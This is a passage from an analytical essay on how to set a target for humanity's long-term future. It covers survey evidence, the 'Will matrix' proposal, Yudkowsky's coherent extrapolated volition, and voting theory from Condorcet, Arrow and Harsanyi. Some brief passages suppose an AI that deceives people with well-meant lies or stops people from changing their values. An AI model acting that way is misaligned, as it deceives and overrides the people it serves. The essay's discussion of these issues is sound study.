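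Some recent work is larger. Kairos Future's *Four Nations, Twelve Tomorrows* surveyed 2,358 people in France, Germany, Poland and Spain in February 2025, using a panel representative by age, gender and region. Participants rated separately how desirable and how likely each of a set of future scenarios seemed. This distinction matters because people may want a future they don't expect. *People want a better world after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found strong support in the UK and the US for a fairer and more sustainable way of life among people who doubted both that it would come about and that others wanted it.

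A fixed list of scenarios can miss what people would have asked for. *What could be?* instead asked supporters of economic equality, action on climate change, and gun control or gun rights to imagine a society that had resolved their issue, then analysed their written descriptions. This leaves more room for imagination, but each person's utopia starts from a problem the researchers chose.

Americans also underestimate how much their society cares about future generations, according to *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2025). In similar US results reported by the Miami Herald, Americans on average extended at least some moral concern about 28 generations, or 700 years, ahead, but guessed that other people's concern faded about 175 years sooner. They thought government should consider people 400 to 425 years ahead, and expected others to support only about 325.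 Someone who thinks they are in a small minority may not bother to support a long-term policy. A public record of what people want could correct this kind of mistake, so it could be useful even if nobody used it to set a target.

### Uninformed and adaptive preferences

An expressed preference may rest on a mistake. Konya and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes nuclear reactors because they believe reactors cause cancer. This person wants a ban as a means of preventing slow and painful deaths, and if the belief is false, a ban won't help. Konya and colleagues therefore recommend giving priority to what people want for its own sake and to preferences based on accurate information. A more radical remedy, covered in the next section, is to work out what people would want if they knew more.

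Konya and colleagues would mostly rely on deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Their best example is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly of 100 people spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters supported repealing the ban. Konya and colleagues conclude that the assembly was a reasonable proxy for an informed public.

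The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The two votes were on different questions, and campaigners had used the assembly's report to persuade voters. A 100-member assembly can easily differ from the population by nine points, so the two-point gap was partly luck. The Irish assembly could also question doctors about abortion, whereas nobody can give expert evidence about daily life ten thousand years from now. *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future* reports that 45% of Australians polled were unsure whether life would be better or worse for humanity by then, and a system that made them choose would record preferences they don't have.

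*Adaptive preferences* are harder to correct. People often stop wanting what they think they can't have. A woman who grew up where girls never went to school may sincerely say that she doesn't want her daughters to go, and a matrix would record her as satisfied. Konya and colleagues suggest that an AI interviewer could keep asking "why?" until a person reached something they wanted for its own sake. That would help with the nuclear reactors, but it would help less with someone whose deepest wishes have adapted to her circumstances. She might need to see other ways of living, which the matrix could include as videos and virtual tours. But whoever chose what to show her would have some influence over what she came to want.

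### People and animals without a vote

Nearly everyone the far future will affect has no row in the matrix. The basic rule uses today's will to evaluate every later time. Future people can still have a say, because Konya and colleagues want the sensing to continue, and each new decision would use the will of whoever is alive. They would lose their say only over irreversible decisions, but those matter most for steering the far future. The paper's first premise gives some reason to avoid such decisions, since humanity can't keep its agency if one generation uses it up.

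Present voters are an imperfect substitute for future people. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports two samples in which 47–61% of respondents prioritised helping people now over treating future people as equally important, while 18–34% preferred equal treatment. Older respondents leaned further towards the present. The Institute for Futures Studies notes that political institutions also tend to represent the living. Most people it surveyed thought that new institutions meant to correct this would make a difference. Such institutions could represent future people in decisions, but they would have to guess what those people will want.

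The appendix to Konya and colleagues' paper offers a formula that includes past and future wills, each with an adjustable weight. The formula is flawed because it averages over future worlds and future wills separately, so it compares some worlds with the wishes of people who wouldn't live in them. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a world of villages whose people love villages or a world of cities whose people love cities. Everyone will be satisfied either way, but half of the formula's comparisons pair villages with people who love cities, or cities with people who love villages. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0, the action gets 0.5 when it should get 1. Using the joint probability of each world and its inhabitants' wills would fix this.

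A deeper problem would remain, because what people will want depends partly on what we do now. If future wills count, the rule favours creating people who are easy to please. If only today's will counts, a far-sighted system following the rule has a reason to stop people from changing their minds, because later generations with different values would make choices that fit today's will less well. Konya and colleagues leave open what role past and future wills should play.

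Animals have no rows either, so they count only as far as people care about them. Schubert and colleagues found that people were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were human. They had expected this because they thought people would focus less on the immediate harm to animals. If they are right, human voters may protect species better than individual animals. Konya and colleagues don't discuss giving animals a vote, but they do ask what would follow if people came to see AI systems as conscious beings with wills of their own. The argument from *humanity's* agency doesn't obviously settle whether animals or such AI systems should have a vote.

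### Manipulation

People would have a reason to corrupt a matrix that guided powerful institutions. Konya and colleagues distinguish attacks meant to wreck the process, such as flooding a discussion with hate speech or crashing the website, from attacks meant to bias the result while it still looks legitimate. The second kind is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed. For example, a group could coordinate its votes, fill the system with bots or alter the stored data.

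The paper proposes requiring proof that each participant is a real person, using software to detect suspicious voting patterns, and publishing data that outsiders can check. An international organisation would run the system, with an endowment large enough that it would never have to please its funders. These measures would make fraud harder. But the organisation would still choose the questions and the prediction model, and as the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe shows, adding one statement can change the outcome even if every vote is genuine.

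People can also try to change what voters want before they vote. Konya and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems, and it gets worse as the system succeeds, because the more the matrix controls, the more there is to gain by influencing the people in it. Checking identities doesn't help, since real people are casting the votes. A campaign that persuades people with good evidence can produce the same votes as one that frightens them with lies, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which took place.

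## Should the target be what people would want if they knew more and thought longer?

Learning that nuclear reactors don't cause cancer would correct one mistaken preference. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), extends this kind of correction to everything everyone wants. He meant it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would predict what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agreed. No human institution could make such predictions, but anyone choosing a target for humanity still has to decide whether improved preferences are a better guide than actual ones.

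### Fred and the two boxes

One of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks a friend for box A, thinking it is there, but the friend knows it is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and his underlying wish for the box with the diamond his *volition*. The friend could tell Fred the truth, let him look, hand him box B or secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets his diamond each time, though he may well care whether his friend told him the truth or arranged the outcome without telling him.

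Working out Fred's volition here takes one extra fact. Larger questions take more, and CEV asks what people would want after four kinds of change. The first is that they *knew more*, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. The second is that they *thought faster*, which also covers thinking longer and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find and prefer a much simpler way.

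They would also be *more the people they wished they were*. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but gives the excuse that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. By Fred's own standard, he would be a better person with less hatred, and that person would be horrified by the plan, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition.

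Finally, they would have *grown up farther together*. Someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become a different person than they would have in company. So the prediction has to include how people influence each other, but it can leave out influences they would rather not have, such as the most addictive trash television.

Yudkowsky, like MacAskill, wants to account for moral mistakes that people today don't know they are making. A target based on today's stated preferences would preserve those mistakes.

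### Spread, muddle and distance

The further someone extrapolates, the less reliable the result. Yudkowsky describes three ways this can happen.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. The more spread, the more likely that acting on the prediction will be a waste. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred wouldn't want a banana once he had it, but would complain if he didn't get it, nothing anyone does will satisfy him.

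*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance, he would readily agree, as he would about box B. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Distance weakens the case for acting on the result because nobody alive can check the reasoning, and small errors add up. If an extrapolation takes twenty steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is a 36% chance that all twenty are right.

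Yudkowsky calls these measures provisional and has no formula for combining them. If spread and muddle become too great, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

He is much stricter about what people may do to each other. A helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. A government that took this advice could tell voters the truth about reactors, but it couldn't overrule them because they would change their minds after fifty years of study.

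### Coherence, and why it is easier to say no

*Coherence* is the extent to which people's extrapolated wishes agree. It depends on how strong and clear those wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Suppose, for simplicity, that we multiply each group's share of humanity by the strength and clarity of its preference, both rated from 0 to 1. If the majority's preference has a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, it scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, and loses to a minority preference with a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 1, which scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09.

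Yudkowsky explains, in a remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV, that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. The word "coherent" therefore doesn't assume that people will agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but who disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent that outcome and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

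As noted earlier, he observes that ruling out a narrow slice of humanity's possible futures takes less influence than directing humanity into one. He infers that it should also take less agreement, and that spread, muddle and distance should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Imagine an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify pressing people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Protecting a few cheesecakes would do little harm if the prediction were wrong.

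Preventing extinction does well by these standards. The distance is short, since almost anyone can understand why they might want humanity to survive. Clear majorities in the surveys described earlier called extinction bad. It does worst on strength, because Americans gave preventing it a low priority, but the effect of reminding people about the long term suggests that more thought would strengthen the preference. Some people who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering might still disagree after reflection. Because their views would be strong and clear, they would get extra weight, but probably not enough to reverse the result.

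A specific utopia might be defined by ten features, such as its population, lifespan, form of government, and attitude to altering minds. If 80% of extrapolated people supported each feature, and their opinions on different features were independent, only about 11% would support all ten. Many of that 11% might still object to closing off every other good future. Under CEV, preventing extinction would therefore have much broader support than building this utopia.

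Building the utopia wouldn't count as a narrow veto even if someone described it as preventing everything else, because "everything else" is an enormously wide slice. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to measure width. Extinction seems narrow if we consider that it is a single, simple kind of outcome, but not very narrow if we consider its probability, which is 0.20 in the four-future example. Narrow vetoes can also add up. If fifty groups each ruled out a different 1% of the probability, together they would rule out half of it, although nobody had agreed to ruling out that much.

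### What the author withdrew

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days and left both versions in the paper. He decided that he had confused a pleasant world for people to live in with an *initial dynamic*. The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs, and it determines what humanity wants to replace it with. The rules about coherence and influence belong to the pleasant world. If the initial dynamic required broad agreement for every large change, people would need the same agreement to remove that requirement, and they might be stuck with the programmers' first guess forever.

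He therefore wanted the whole procedure to be open to rewriting if the win was clear enough. This avoids locking in the original procedure but risks locking in a mistake, since an error in the first extrapolation could also cause everything to be rewritten. The asymmetry between preventing and directing still seems sensible for any choice that people can't undo.

Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2005, but he didn't. The Arbital article still presents it as the ideal aim for a superintelligence, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. Because CEV is too difficult for a first attempt, he would start with an AI that carries out limited tasks and perhaps use CEV for the second.

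In 2023 Yudkowsky added a correction about bargaining. One way to reconcile people's volitions is to have representatives negotiate, with a randomly chosen person becoming dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great bargaining power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, the rest would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% can demand every resource in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to implement CEV.

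### Would reflection bring people together?

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that a prediction of humanity's future is a probability distribution over many futures, and that people might want different things in each. He doubted that any single volition would hold across all of them, no matter how powerful the predictor.

CEV allows for this because it treats such variation as spread and doesn't need to predict each individual. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support some proposal. That might be enough to act on even if nobody could identify those people. He accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in common, in which case the AI should shut down.

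Hibbard's practical objection is harder to answer. If one careful project shuts down safely because it finds no agreement, other people can still build a superintelligence with some other aim. He also disliked the idea of computing a "final" volition in advance, and preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. This second objection partly misreads the proposal, which describes only a first step, after which people would vote directly once they were wise enough. Continuing interaction does let people object along the way, but an AI that talks to them every day can also influence what they say they want.

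Yudkowsky is optimistic mainly because he expects hatreds to cancel out and goodwill to add up. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. However, people who love everyone can still disagree about what is good for others. For example, a missionary may want to save every soul, while an equally well-meaning atheist may want to free everyone from religion.

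*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the assumption that humanity has a hidden common goal. On this view, people have the rich and particular morality of their own culture, with no more universal morality beneath it for an AI to find. If so, learning more facts may leave cultures as far apart as before. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that CEV doesn't require complete agreement, and that people with different preferences already live together without conflict. Both can be right if people's values overlap enough to rule out catastrophes but too little to choose among the remaining futures.

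According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), even one person's preferences can have gaps, either because some options are incomparable or because there is no clear way to compare what the person wants at different times. More information may not fill these gaps. Someone could know everything about life as a violinist and life as a surgeon and still be unable to rank them.

Preferences can also be circular. The Arbital article describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, work out which the person would enjoy most, or explain the inconsistency and ask again. Failing that, the helper could let them choose and make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned. Here too, it is easier to know which outcomes to prevent than which to aim for, because the person clearly doesn't want to be poisoned.

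### Does the order of learning matter?

Someone who spends a year in a monastery and then a year at a trading firm may find the firm shallow. If they do the two in the opposite order, they may find the monastery dull. The same experiences can lead to different values, depending on their order. Ten experiences can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that it is unworkable to equate a person's good with what they would want if fully informed. Choosing properly between two lives seems to require having lived both, but living one changes how the other feels. The fully informed version of the person could perhaps forget each life before living the next, but Sobel objected to that too.

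Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that an AI could compare models of the lives without living or forgetting any of them. He also doubts that the right judgement is always the one you would make after leading a life. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He thinks the extrapolation should judge future experiences by his present values rather than by the feelings they would produce.

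This rule handles heroin well, but it might also discount the love a new parent feels for a child, or the pleasure of someone who discovers music late in life. We need some way to tell an addiction from a discovery, and present values may not provide one. Yudkowsky admits that his answer only moves this difficulty into the construction of the volition.

When different orders lead to different values, CEV can treat the disagreement as spread and favor none of those values. But someone must still choose which orders to try and how much weight to give each. For example, the percentages would change if most of the orders started in the monastery.

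Predicting what people would want also has a practical limit, because a model accurate enough to predict how someone would react to a whole life might itself be a conscious person. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2004 and worried that limiting the models to avoid it would bias the results.

### Would the better-informed self be a stranger?

Long before CEV, philosophers used a similar idea to explain what is good for one person. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which your good is what you would want yourself to want if you considered your situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) says such accounts are attractive because they offer a bird's-eye view of all the lives you might lead.

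According to Norlin's (1995) review, she objects that your better-informed self may not care about what you care about, and may not be a possible person at all. For example, a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her better-informed self would need empathy to understand the hurt, but if she has none, it is unclear why she should care what an empathetic self wants. Similarly, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like it.

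The pie case is easier, because a sensible adviser knows that she hates chocolate and will recommend something else. For the tactless friend, CEV's answer depends on whether she wishes she were kinder. If she does, the adviser's empathy is something she wants to have herself. If she doesn't, the advice may be excellent, but it is hard to see how it expresses her own volition.

Rosati also argues that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness and still have enough personality left to prefer one. Norlin thinks she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments work against *full* information, meaning everything there is to know about the options. They would not apply to a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

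Other philosophers limit the adviser in related ways. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what my fully informed self can reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the standards for judging someone's life mustn't be completely alien to their own ends. Both fit with Yudkowsky's distrust of long distances. But the restriction is a problem for anyone trying to steer the far future, because wishes that people today could come to understand may give little guidance about civilisations they couldn't understand.

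The adviser might even conclude that the original person would be better off dead, just as someone used to a perfect life might feel after returning to an ordinary one. In the same comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky blames this on the adviser measuring gains and losses from its happy position, since people typically feel losses at least twice as strongly as gains. The adviser should instead ask how the life feels to the person living it. Another commenter observes that if a perfect life is possible, the obvious advice is to give the person one.

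Yudkowsky doesn't think humanity's CEV would have any moral authority, and he wouldn't feel at all obliged to change his mind if it differed from his own view. That is a sensible way to treat a prediction of what people would want, but the AI acting on the prediction would have overwhelming power, and most of us would want a justification for obeying it. Part of his answer is that CEV should provide something like emergency first aid and leave people to work out their own future.

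### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

A passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, explains that people who define value by ideal responses typically think the ideal response *makes* something valuable, rather than detecting a value that exists independently. If that is right, no further fact shows that calm reflection is better than passionate reflection, or that a person should learn everything instead of only what matters to them. If values were independent facts, we could defend idealised preferences the same way we defend trusting well-informed people about the time of day, since they are usually more likely to get the facts right.

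Defenders of the approach differ on how much knowledge to assume. Murphy (1999) notes that Henry Sidgwick and Railton asked for perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt asked only for established facts. The Arbital article concedes that even "know more" seems to depend on values.

Yudkowsky responds by starting from the person as they are. Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser is circular, so he instead asks how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then puts the next question to that improved self, and so on. But the final self's approval is a weak test, because people who have been successfully brainwashed also approve of their brainwashing. We could also require the earlier self to approve each step in advance, but then a sufficiently narrow-minded person would never learn anything.

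The procedure must also specify whose volition to extrapolate. CEV includes every living human but no animals, on the grounds that humans will protect animals if they would care about them after reflection. A commenter on the Arbital article lists other possibilities, such as everyone who has ever lived, everyone who will live, all creatures whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate, or the living weighted by their influence. The commenter thinks none of these is the obvious choice. If humans would not care about animals after reflection, excluding animals would leave them unprotected.

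The same article compares CEV to an experiment. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on how to measure it, and people with different morals might agree on a method before anyone knows the result. That would be better than arguing about utopias. But the physicists already believe the electron has one mass, while people with different morals may have no single answer to find. In that case, their choice of method partly creates the result.

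### What if bad values survive?

Yudkowsky accepts that reflection might not make people kind. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish at heart, they wouldn't vote to hurt themselves, but they might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He observes that anyone who condemns this must be using a standard that comes from a human mind, where an extrapolation could find it. This shows that some people have the standard, but not that most do.

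The Arbital article suggests a check. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then asks the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project for a yes or no. If the answer is no, it tries again without those parts of people that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. After a second no, it shuts down. The contributors can't design the future this way, since they have only three possible results, but they do get a veto that nobody else has. (Yudkowsky has other reasons for not simply using the builders' own volition.)

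*Position* (2026) instead proposes requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever anyone would want. It describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", so an AI that followed CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. CEV already relies on accuracy and competence to make its predictions, so the proposal adds only honesty and predictable rules. Yudkowsky would object to building in any such list, since he writes that if he set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. But the same doubt applies to his extrapolation procedure, which is also the work of fallible people and is far harder to inspect than a rule against lying.

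He also considers a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result and could only say yes or no. But good futures can be shocking too. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and even an abolitionist might wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extrapolation has a 90% chance of a good result worth 100, and that stopping is worth 0. Suppose also that the judge would reject half of the bad results and a fifth of the good ones. Using the judge would then cut the chance of a bad result from 10% to 5% and the chance of a good one from 90% to 72%. The judge is worth having only if a bad result is worse than −360. If stopping were worth 50 because people could try again, the threshold would be −130.

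## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one target?

Even if we knew what everyone would want after long reflection, their wishes might conflict. Yudkowsky's coherence test permits action only where wishes agree. To choose among the futures people still disagree about, we need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice.

### Majorities that go round in circles

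Suppose three equal-sized groups must choose among three futures. In Garden, people stay on a restored Earth. In Expansion, they settle the galaxy. In Uploads, they leave their bodies and live as software.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Garden | Expansion | Uploads |
| Group 2 | Expansion | Uploads | Garden |
| Group 3 | Uploads | Garden | Expansion |

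Groups 1 and 3 prefer Garden to Expansion, groups 1 and 2 prefer Expansion to Uploads, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Uploads to Garden. Whichever future they choose, there is another that two thirds of the people prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

If the groups voted on two futures first and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would choose the future. A majority would still prefer one of the rejected futures, and could vote to switch to it if the decision were reversible. If it weren't, a choice that depended on the order of the votes would be permanent.

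### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that majority voting isn't the only method with this kind of problem. He looked for a way to turn people's rankings into a group ranking that meets five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one future to another, so does the group.
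4. Nobody is a dictator, someone whose preferences the group ranking follows no matter what everyone else wants.
5. How the group ranks two futures depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. We therefore have to choose which one to give up, though each looks modest on its own.

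We could give up the first if we knew that people's preferences had a convenient shape. Suppose the only question is how much of space to settle, and everyone likes a future less the further it is from their own favourite amount. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. This can't work for our three groups, because whichever future we put in the middle of the line, some group ranks it last. Discussion may help by getting people to see a choice as lying along one line, and there is some evidence that it does, but whole futures differ in many ways at once.

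Disputes over resources are even worse for majority voting. If three groups each want as much as possible for themselves, any division loses to one that takes something from one group and shares it between the other two.

The *Borda count* violates the fifth condition. Voters rank the options, each option gets points for its place in each ranking, and the highest total wins. Suppose one voter ranks four futures A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. First place earns four points and last place earns one, so B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, even though no voter has changed whether they rank A above B. Borda reportedly answered the objection about dishonest voting by saying that his method was intended for honest people.

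If we weaken the second condition by allowing the group's ties to be inconsistent, but keep Arrow's other conditions, the only methods left give each member of some set of people a veto. The group prefers one future to another whenever all of these people do, and never when any of them prefers the other. If everybody has a veto, this is a reasonable way to rule out futures that everyone dislikes, but it would leave our three groups with a three-way tie.

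Arrow also assumed that people provide only rankings. Letting them grade each future avoids the theorem and keeps all five conditions, restated for grades. Suppose group 1 grades Garden excellent, Expansion good and Uploads terrible. Group 2 grades Expansion excellent, Uploads acceptable and Garden terrible, and group 3 grades Uploads excellent, Garden acceptable and Expansion terrible. If we rank futures by their middle grade, Expansion wins with a "good", while the other two each get an "acceptable". Yet groups 1 and 3 both prefer Garden to Expansion. The method also depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "good". If people's standards may differ widely, we learn no more from grades than from rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

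### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, showed what happens if we use the strength of people's preferences, measured by gambles. The measure works like Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for the value of futures, except that each person has their own scale of utility, from 0 for their worst future to 1 for their best.

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society respects unanimous preferences, including preferences between gambles. He proved that the social value of a future *f* must then be a weighted sum of its utilities to individuals:

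V(*f*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*f*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*f*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*f*)

where *u*₁(*f*) is the utility of *f* to the first person and *w*₁ is that person's weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why the combined target has to be a sum of individual utilities. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like in both gambles, so neither has a reason to prefer one gamble, and society must be indifferent between them.

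Since society uses expected utility, the value of pleasing both plus the value of pleasing neither must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. If pleasing neither is worth 0, the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two. When only Ann's fruit changes, society has to follow her preferences, so the value to society rises in proportion to her utility.

Someone who cares about equality could object that the two gambles aren't equally good. The first always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut. Harsanyi's assumptions don't allow society to care about this difference if Ann and Bob don't.

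*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to an AI that combines everyone's wishes, and warns that any rule except a weighted sum can make choices that are bad for everybody. For example, suppose two groups must choose between a compromise worth 0.4 to each and a coin toss for a future worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Both prefer the toss, because its expected value to each is 0.5. A planner who wants to avoid leaving anyone with nothing might score each outcome by multiplying the two groups' utilities. The compromise scores 0.16 and either result of the toss scores 0, so the planner imposes the compromise even though both groups prefer the toss.

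The planner could instead multiply the groups' *expected* utilities. The toss then scores 0.25 and wins. But once the coin lands, one group has nothing, and the planner would want to toss again. This planner respects unanimity but doesn't follow expected utility, because the toss counts as better than either of its results. People who value a fair chance in itself, like the two peoples with incompatible hopes in the earlier example, may accept this. An equally weighted sum gives a coin toss the same score as simply handing the future to one of them.

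*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society slightly violates the theorem's unanimity condition, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

### Comparing people and choosing the weights

Adding up people's utilities seems to require comparing one person's with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. Ann's choices between gambles can show that she likes apples 0.8 times as much as her favourite fruit, but not whether her favourite matters more to her than Bob's does to him. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if the measurements can't be compared between people.

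*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) emphasises that adding utilities requires comparing them between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem itself neither assumes nor implies that such comparisons are possible, because the weights convert each person's scale into social value. Harsanyi thought we must act *as if* we could make these comparisons, even when we lack the facts to do so. These positions differ little in practice, because someone still has to choose the weights.

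Sen also objected that utilities measured by gambles may not measure how well off people are. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving two people five units of well-being each then produces a total utility of about 4.5, while giving one person ten and the other none produces only 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, so a sum of utilities isn't what utilitarians traditionally wanted. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi by suggesting, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe it, that there was never a precise fact about amounts of well-being, and that gambles are a reasonable way to make the idea precise. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend him by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and showing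 that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of it.

This dispute matters less here, since a target based on preferences is meant to reflect what people want, whether or not it makes them better off. The weights matter a great deal. Here are some made-up utilities for the three groups, which fit their rankings:

| | Garden | Expansion | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
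| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Group 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **1.9** | **1.2** |

With equal weights Expansion wins, because group 1 likes it almost as much as Garden. If group 3 counts double, Uploads wins with 2.2.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but further conditions can, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains. The best-known result is *relative utilitarianism*, in which everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, as in the table, and everyone has the same weight. This stops people from gaining influence by claiming to have extremely strong preferences.

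However, relative utilitarianism gives up Arrow's fifth condition. Suppose we add a fourth future, which groups 1 and 3 rate at 0. Group 2 finds it horrifying, and places it nine times as far below Garden as Expansion is above it. Rescaling group 2's ratings so that the new future gets 0 puts Garden at 0.9, Uploads at 0.92 and Expansion at 1. The totals become 2.2 for Garden, 1.92 for Uploads and 1.9 for Expansion. Garden now wins because we added a future that nobody would choose. Group 2's fear of that future compressed its ratings of the other three, so it has less influence on the choice between them. We saw a similar problem with the Will matrix, where adding a statement could change the result. The problem is especially serious for the far future, because there is no obvious place to end the list of possible horrors.

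### Disagreement about probabilities

Harsanyi's result also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose two groups both claim a large region of space. Sharing it peacefully is worth 0.6 to each group, winning a war over it is worth 1, and losing is worth 0. Each group is 80% sure that it would win, so each expects 0.8 from fighting, and both prefer war to sharing.

The two groups can't both be right about their chances of winning, because those chances can't add up to more than 100%. Whatever the true chances are, the groups' expected utilities from fighting add up to at most 1, compared with 1.2 from sharing. So a society that gives the groups equal weight and uses a single set of probabilities has to choose peace, even though everyone in it wants to fight. That seems right, since the groups agree on fighting only because at least one is badly mistaken.

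One remedy is to respect unanimous preferences only where people also agree about the probabilities. Where they disagree, we could first combine their forecasts and then use the result to calculate each person's expected utility. But people disagree widely about probabilities such as the risk of extinction, and as the asteroid example showed, two sensible ways of averaging a range of estimates can lead to opposite recommendations.

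### Drawing lots, bargaining and dividing

We could also give up Arrow's second condition and produce a set of chances instead of a ranking. In a *lottery over favourites*, each group names the future it most wants, and the chance of that future being chosen is proportional to the group's size. This method doesn't require comparing utilities, and nobody gains by lying about their favourite.

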